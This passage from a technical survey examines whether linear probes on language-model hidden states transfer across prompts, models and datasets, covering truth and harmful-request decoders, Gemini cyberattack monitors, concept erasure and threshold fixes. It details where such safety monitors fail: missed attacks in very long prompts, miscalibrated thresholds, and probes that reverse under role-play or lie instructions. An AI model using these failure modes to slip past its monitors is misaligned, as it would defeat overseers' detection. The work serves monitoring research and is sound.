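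In the first of two transfer tests, they trained a decoder to distinguish two of the words under one set of rules and tested it under the other. Accuracy was 0.992 in sessions where the model did not infer the switch and 0.994 in sessions where it did, a difference that was not significant. The words' identities do not change with the rules, and decoders could read them from the lower layers onward.

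Second, they trained a decoder to tell the two sets of rules apart on one pair of words and tested it on the other pair. This decoder did better when the model had inferred the switch:

| | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, tested on the same words | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Rules, tested on different words | 0.754 | 0.850 |

Most of the improvement on different words also appears on the same words, so the rules became easier to decode in general. The loss from changing the words shrank only from 0.034 to 0.012, and from 0.029 to 0.006 in the higher layers, where the decoders were most accurate. Inference is therefore associated with better transfer, but mainly because it is also associated with a clearer signal.

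### A new model, the same prompts

The context can also stay fixed while the model changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained decoders to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor is the developer's chat model, and the other is a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on text written by its larger model R1. The prompts come from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos tested each decoder on a type of request absent from its training data.

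The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the decoder's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 from its value on the base model. On requests from another collection, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

The comparison with the base model makes transfer look slightly better than it was, because the successors separate the two classes more clearly than the base models do. The transfer gap compares the old decoder with one trained on the successor, and it ranges from 0.006 to 0.033 on XSTest. That is still small, and the geometry explains why. The cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so if the direction turned and nothing else changed, the old decoder would keep 82% of the separation between the classes. We can convert the AUROC of the successor's own decoder into a separation, multiply it by the cosine, and convert back:

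| Distilled successor of | Rotation | Its own decoder | Predicted from the angle | Old decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.881 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.930 | 0.886 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.923 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.958 | 0.932 | 0.942 |

Even the full predicted loss is at most 0.048. A rotation of 35 degrees is a mild test of a decoder compared with Llama, where the decoders for the bare and instructed templates were almost 90 degrees apart.

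All four old decoders did better than predicted. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is perpendicular to the decoder's weights and so cannot affect its scores. The excess may also be due to chance, because it is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty only for the Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair, and results for the chat models fell both above and below the prediction.

Changing the dataset reduced performance more than changing the model did. On the base models themselves, AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest but only 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, whose safe requests also sound harmful. A threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench, because their scores were lower overall. A monitor that kept the XSTest threshold would therefore miss most harmful requests like those in OR-Bench, even in the model it was built for.

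### Four conditions for reuse

**The model should be performing the same task.** The clearest evidence is that decoders align closely across differently worded instructions to judge a statement. *The Representational Geometry of Number* also found that closely related tasks, such as naming a number's successor and its predecessor, shared more of their subspace than most tasks did. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) gives the model a common task by adding an instruction to classify the input, then reads the hidden states. Decoders of malicious inputs transfer better between datasets with this instruction. The criterion it names makes little difference, and even meaningless labels help, so "the same task" may mean a task as broad as sorting inputs into classes. The paper does not claim that its decoders detect harmfulness itself, so the better transfer could still come from a shared cue.

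**The property should have the same role in that task.** When a model judges ordinary facts, the truth of the statement determines the right answer, whether the statement is about triangles or hobbits. When it defers to a user who claims expertise, the user's opinion determines the answer. A shared task is not enough, since Lampinen's team found that their decoder reversed on questions about chakras even though the question format and layer stayed the same. This condition is the hardest to check in advance, because researchers often want a decoder to find out what determines the model's answer.

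**The decoder should use a layer where the model has finished computing the property in both contexts.** On factual retrieval, Poulis and colleagues found that decoders from different late layers point in similar directions, while those from early layers do not. Truth becomes readable at a later layer for equations than for facts about cities, so a layer that works for the facts may be too early for the equations. Choosing a layer that works for the context where the property appears last is safer. However, Mallen's team found that decoders at very late layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth.

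**The decoder should read the hidden state at a matching position.** Asking "Is the following correct?" hardly changed the truth decoder's direction until the researchers also moved the reading point past "Answer:". Not every change of position matters, though, since decoders gave much the same results when Sturgeon's team moved statements from the user's turn to the assistant's. The important difference may be whether the model has only read the statement or has reached the point where it must answer. If so, the effect of position is partly an effect of the task. Separating position from task would require training decoders at both points under every template and testing them across all the combinations.

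## Finding a decoder that works in several contexts

When a decoder fails in a new context, a different decoder may work in both the old and new contexts. Researchers disagree about whether truth has such a shared decoder. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that language models have several geometries of truth that cannot be reconciled. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, however, reports a single decoder that worked on all the paper's datasets, including the two kinds of lie that decoders trained on ordinary facts had missed.

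### What the two sides measured

Azizian and colleagues decoded whether a model's own answer was correct. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and had a language model grade the answers. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the token that ends the answer. The results were similar with two other models, an earlier layer and a neighbouring token.

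The decoders transferred among the datasets that test recall of facts and mostly failed elsewhere. The decoders from two of the recall datasets had a cosine similarity above 0.7, but most pairs of decoders were below 0.5. Among decoders trained with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, most pairs had less than 15% overlap in the coordinates they used.

Azizian and colleagues then tried to build a decoder for each task from the other six. Training on the six together gave a much lower AUROC than training on the target task. A mixture of 16 small nonlinear networks, with a layer that chose among them, did no better. They also tried a weighted sum of the six tasks' decoders, using labels from the target task to choose the weights. This still did worse than training directly on the target task, so the best direction for that task was not a combination of the other six.

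However, a decoder trained on all seven tasks at once did only slightly worse than seven separate decoders. A joint decoder also succeeded in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, where it was likewise trained on every domain it was tested on. Both results show that one linear decoder can work in many contexts if it is trained on all of them. Neither shows how well such a decoder would work in a context left out of training, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* warns that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

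The decoders in the two papers also detected different properties. Most of the statements in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* are simple claims that a 70-billion-parameter model should be able to classify as true or false. When a smaller model makes a mistake in a mathematics problem, it may not represent its answer as false. An error detector may then rely on signs of difficulty, which could differ between arithmetic and trivia. Azizian and colleagues' result is a good reason not to trust an error detector on a new type of question, but it is weaker evidence on whether familiar true statements share a direction.

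### A sum of specific directions

A joint decoder can also work in every training context without using anything the contexts share. Suppose K contexts encode truth along K perpendicular directions, one per context, with equal strength and equal noise. The sum of these directions has a cosine of 1/√K with each of them. If ‖u‖/2σ is 2, as in the earlier examples, a decoder that uses this sum is 92.1% accurate with two contexts and 77.5% accurate with seven. If ‖u‖/2σ is 5, the decoder is still 97.1% accurate with seven contexts.

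Azizian and colleagues' joint decoder may be a sum of task-specific directions, because adding up the seven separate decoders worked about as well as training one on all the tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* likewise suggests that its general directions may be sums of specific ones. Testing on a context left out of training can distinguish such a sum from a shared feature, because the sum would perform at chance there. By that standard, the five kinds of truth in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* do share something, because a decoder trained on one kind worked on the others. For sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, only the joint decoder worked, so the evidence for a shared feature is weaker.

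### Taking directions out one at a time

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to separate directions shared across contexts from context-specific ones. The method trains a decoder, scales its weights w to length 1 and replaces every hidden state h with h − (w·h)w. This removes the component along w, so the next decoder has to use a direction perpendicular to it. Repeating these steps produces a series of mutually perpendicular directions.

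In the first stage, the researchers trained each decoder on all domains together to find directions that worked in every one. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. In the second stage, they trained on one domain at a time, using what was left. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a dataset about insider trading, and the next few also did well in every domain. Most directions from the second stage were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

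INLP can find several truth directions even when the model has only one, because it removes the direction of the decoder's weights, which may differ from the concept direction. In the earlier example with correlated noise, only the first coordinate carried truth, and Fisher's weights were (1, −0.8). Removing that direction leaves (0.8, 1), along which a new decoder is still 82.5% accurate, so INLP would count two truth directions.

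Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) avoids this by making the two class means equal, after which a linear decoder can't achieve a lower training loss than a constant guess. For a property with two classes, it replaces h with

h′ = h − u · [uᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [uᵀΣ⁻¹u]

where u is the concept direction, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the hidden states. In other words, it subtracts a multiple of u from each hidden state, and Fisher's decoder sets the multiple.

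The researchers erased one kind of truth at a time, retrained a decoder for every domain and tested each decoder on all of them. Accuracy fell to chance for decoders of the erased kind, while the others stayed almost perfect in their own domains. This is weak evidence that the kinds of truth have separate directions, because LEACE removes only one direction here, and part of any concept direction that is not exactly parallel to it remains. If two concept directions have a cosine of 0.98 and the noise is equal in all directions, erasing one leaves about 20% of the other's length. With ‖u‖/2σ at 10, a decoder can still reach 97.7% accuracy using what remains.

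The retrained decoders transferred to some domains and failed completely in others, and which domains they worked in depended on which kind of truth had been erased. This fits the paper's view that many directions are shared by some domains but not all.

### Which directions change the answers

The researchers also added these directions to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of an incorrect answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the incorrect one by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively.

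The match between the training data and the test may explain this result. Most of the specific directions came from factual data similar to the test questions, and the specific direction for sycophancy did even worse than the general one. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model uses the specific directions and ignores the general one.

Good decoder weights can also be poor steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a series of directions running from a regularised version of Fisher's discriminant to the difference of means. They set the steering strength of each direction so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best steering direction was always closer to the difference of means than the best decoder was. INLP directions are decoder weights,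 so the general INLP direction could steer badly even if the model uses the feature it decodes.

This matters little for monitoring, because a monitor only has to decode the property. The available methods for getting a decoder that works in the target context need very different data.

### Training on varied contexts

A decoder trained on several contexts fits its training data less well if it relies on features that work in only some of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* with an unusually large collection of datasets. They trained decoders on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, first using only TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions for measuring truthfulness, and then using 41 datasets from 14 types of task. The test datasets came from three other types: short questions, summaries and sentence completion.

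| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other types of task | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus training data from the test datasets | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Training on more varied data raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points without any labels from the target tasks. The decoders also beat asking the model whether the answer was correct, which scored 64.8%. For logistic regression, labels from the target would have added another ten points, so the results give some support to both sides of the dispute.

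The number of datasets mattered more than their size. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so this remedy needs less data than it might seem. But some of the gain could come from a cue that the datasets share. A language model usually wrote the wrong answers for datasets that had none, such as TriviaQA, and a decoder could learn to recognise that model's style.

Varying the training data helps a decoder handle changes only in the features that were varied, which is why adding opposite-day prompts did not prevent the reversal in the chakras conversation.

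### Recentring and resetting the threshold

Recentring, which needs no labels, works when the new context moves all items by roughly the same vector. *NEO* (2025) found such a pattern in a vision model's embeddings of corrupted images. When the images lost contrast, for example, the coordinate that changed most was among the same 20 or so of 768 for 95% of the images. Subtracting the mean brought the embeddings' directions nearly as close to the originals as subtracting the actual average shift did.

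The method assumes that the target's classes are balanced, which they rarely are in monitoring. If a share p of the items is positive, the overall mean lies (p − ½)u away from the midpoint between the classes. For example, if a detector of harmful requests has ‖u‖ = 4, σ = 1 and perfect alignment, and 1% of requests are harmful, the overall mean nearly coincides with the mean of the harmless requests. A threshold there would flag 48% of harmless requests, compared with 2.3% at the midpoint. A researcher who knows p can correct for this by moving the threshold.

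Labelled examples from the target dataset avoid the problem because they locate the threshold directly. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) decoded whether a passage contains the answer to a question in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. Their direction still separated the two classes across datasets, but the best threshold changed. On three of four datasets, it transferred better than logistic regression by an average of 8.1%, and resetting the threshold with labels from the target dataset increased this advantage to 9.7%.

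Average accuracy can stay high even when a misplaced threshold causes many errors in some transfers. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested decoders on all 380 ordered pairs of 20 domains. AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, and average accuracy fell only from 0.903 to 0.880. But a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate in its own domain had a rate of 26% to 31% in the worst twentieth of the transfers, where accuracy fell to about 0.556. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports another kind of miscalibration. Its decoders consistently underestimated how much was at stake in a conversation, relative to GPT-4o's judgments.

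Changing a decoder's threshold cannot correct a poor ranking of answers. Azizian and colleagues wanted their decoder to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. They set its threshold using conformal prediction, which calculates the threshold from labelled data from the training tasks.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 52% |
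| Conformal | 25% | 56% |
| Conformal, adapted to several tasks | 9% | 24% |

The last method met the target comfortably but rejected three quarters of the correct answers. When the scores barely separate correct answers from wrong ones, accepting few wrong answers requires accepting few answers overall.

### Carrying the decoder over with a map

If the direction has changed, a map between the two contexts can correct the decoder without labels. As noted earlier, the map has to run from the target B back to the source A, because a map fitted from A to B may have no inverse. Suppose regression on paired hidden states gives h_A ≈ M·h_B + b, with hidden states written as columns. The old decoder's score is then

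w·h_A ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·b

so the weights for B are Mᵀw, and the threshold falls by w·b.

Sadeghi and Becker used this method to move decoders between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, fitting the maps on text unrelated to the property. The transferred decoders beat chance by 81% to 91% as much as the target model's own decoder did. For example, if the target model's own decoder had an AUROC of 0.90, the transferred one would have between 0.82 and 0.86. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved a decoder from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter one, where it did about as well as a decoder trained on the larger model.

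Leask and Al Moubayed propose decoders that need no correction of this kind. They write the decoder's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten hidden states, in a form that affine changes do not affect. Using this method, they found that simple transformations explain part of why some decoders fail to transfer from base models to fine-tuned versions.

These results are for maps between models. A map between prompts would be fitted to pairs of activations from the same items under both prompts, which are easy to collect. But anyone who can collect these pairs could also run each new item under the source prompt and use the old decoder there. A map is useful mainly when that second run would take too much compute, or when the item is hard to separate from the surrounding text.

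Neither method helps when the property itself depends on the context. You can't tell whether a model is lying in a particular conversation by decoding the same sentence in a neutral prompt. A map fitted on neutral text would also miss a reversal that occurs only for one subject, such as chakras.

### Removing a nonlinearity

Theory from Yang and colleagues suggests a remedy that needs no data from the target. They proved that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, the nonlinearity multiplies α by a factor between 0 and 1, which they call the attenuation law. The law covers leaky ReLU, which includes ReLU as a special case, and the error function, an S-shaped curve.

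Two units are enough to show the effect. As before, let s be +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and let c be +1 in context A and −1 in context B. One unit receives s + c and the other receives s − c.

| Sentence | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A, true | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| A, false | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| B, true | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| B, false | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Before ReLU, the concept direction is (2, 2) in both contexts, so α is 1. After ReLU, each unit responds to truth in only one context. The direction is then (2, 0) in A and (0, 2) in B, so α is 0.

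Yang and colleagues tried to undo this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model. In the block just before the hidden states they read, they replaced the nonlinearity (GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU) with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. They then trained decoders on 40 word pairs to tell which of two languages a word came from, and tested them on 40 other pairs. Across 18 language pairs, the average cosine between the word pairs' difference vectors rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and average accuracy rose from 0.944 to 0.953. Accuracy fell for only one language pair, French and Spanish, from 0.850 to 0.838.

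That one decrease is one word out of 80, and the average gain is even smaller. The test also changed only the words, not the prompt, so it is unclear how much the method would help with the failures described in earlier sections. The method can't remove interactions that earlier blocks have already created. It also alters the hidden states, so the researcher has to retrain the decoder in the source context and run the altered model on every new input.

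### Long prompts and the Gemini decoders

A decoder can also fail because of how it combines tokens. Kramár and colleagues studied this in the cyberattack detectors they built at Google DeepMind. They trained the detectors on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by placing a request before, after or among large amounts of code.

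The table gives error rates for some of their designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job. The attention designs, which are not linear, pass each hidden state through a small network and learn how much weight to give each token.

| Design | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, multi-turn | False alarms, multi-turn |
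|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

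The first two designs both learn their weights by averaging over all tokens during training. They differ only in how they combine the scores at test time, and that difference cuts the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. The direction therefore still worked on long prompts. A 100-token request inside 900,000 tokens contributes only one part in 9,000 to an average, so the signal almost disappears.

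Taking a maximum solves this but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because each additional token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it, a prompt of 900,000 such tokens would trigger a false alarm 59% of the time. Averaging over a short window before taking the maximum smooths out isolated spikes, which probably explains why the ten-token design gave few false alarms on long prompts.

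Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones, so for this shift a better design could replace more varied data. Conversations with several turns remained difficult even though the training data included them, and the designs that missed the fewest attacks in these conversations also raised the most false alarms. This comparison is rough because the false-alarm rates move in steps of about 1.6 percentage points, which suggests that the test set had only about 61 harmless conversations.

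Kramár and colleagues also used the decoder's answer for clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the combination had a lower error rate than either model alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlapped. This method limits the harm from poor transfer only when the decoder's score is uncertain, and a reversed decoder can give wrong answers with confident scores.

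### Retraining on a few labels

With plenty of labels from the target, the obvious remedy is a new decoder. With few labels, it may do worse than the old one. Suppose n labelled examples, half of them true, are available for a difference of means, and the hidden states vary equally along d directions with standard deviation σ. Each coordinate of the estimated direction then has an error variance of 4σ²/n, and the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is approximately

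‖u‖ / √(‖u‖² + 4dσ²/n)

With ‖u‖ = 4 and σ = 1, the new decoder's accuracy is:

| Labels | d = 100 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.9% | 60.9% |
| 200 | 97.0% | 79.1% |

The first column is probably closer to real hidden states, which vary mainly along a limited number of directions. A threshold takes far less data to fit because it is a single number. Twenty labels are enough to estimate the midpoint of the scores to within about 0.22σ, an error that lowers accuracy by only a fraction of a point.

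Another option is to start from the old decoder. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compares two ways to do this. One trains a decoder on synthetic conversations and then fine-tunes it on a sample of real ones, and the other trains on both together. Either should need fewer new labels than training a new decoder from scratch, if the old direction is still partly right.

### Choosing a remedy

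A truth decoder might be 93% accurate in its source context but 62% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.90, in a target context where half of the statements are true. A decoder trained on plentiful data from the target might be 92% accurate there.

The last figure shows that the information is still present in linear form, and the transfer gap is 30 points. We can divide up this gap by converting the AUROC into the accuracy the old decoder would have with the best threshold. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a separation α‖u‖/2σ of 0.91, which gives an accuracy of 82%. The misplaced threshold therefore accounts for 20 of the 30 points. The other 10 come from a mismatch in the decoder's direction or from extra noise along it.

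The first step is to recentre the decoder, which should raise accuracy to about 82% and is safe here because the classes are balanced. Whether to replace the direction as well depends on the number of labels. The target's own decoder has a separation of 1.41, so by the formula above, with d = 100, a new difference-of-means decoder would outperform the recentred one at about 36 labels. With fewer labels, a map fitted on unlabelled pairs is a better choice.

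Other results for the same source decoder would call for different remedies:

| Target accuracy | Target AUROC | Accuracy of target-trained decoder | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.98 | 92% | Threshold moved | Recentre or reset the threshold |
| 54% | 0.55 | 92% | Direction turned, or noise grew along it | Map the decoder, train on more contexts or retrain |
| 9% | 0.03 | 92% | Direction reversed | Find out what the decoder tracks |
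| 60% | 0.64 | 61% | Little linear information | Try another layer, token or way of pooling |

In the third row, reversing the signs of the weights would give 91% accuracy. But if a role-play or an instruction to lie caused the original reversal, the new signs would be wrong once the role-play or instruction no longer applied.

All of these diagnoses require labels from the target. With 50 true and 50 false examples, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to tell the rows apart. Without labels, the clearest warning is the share of statements the decoder classifies as true. In the worked example, that share would be about 87%, although only half the statements are true.
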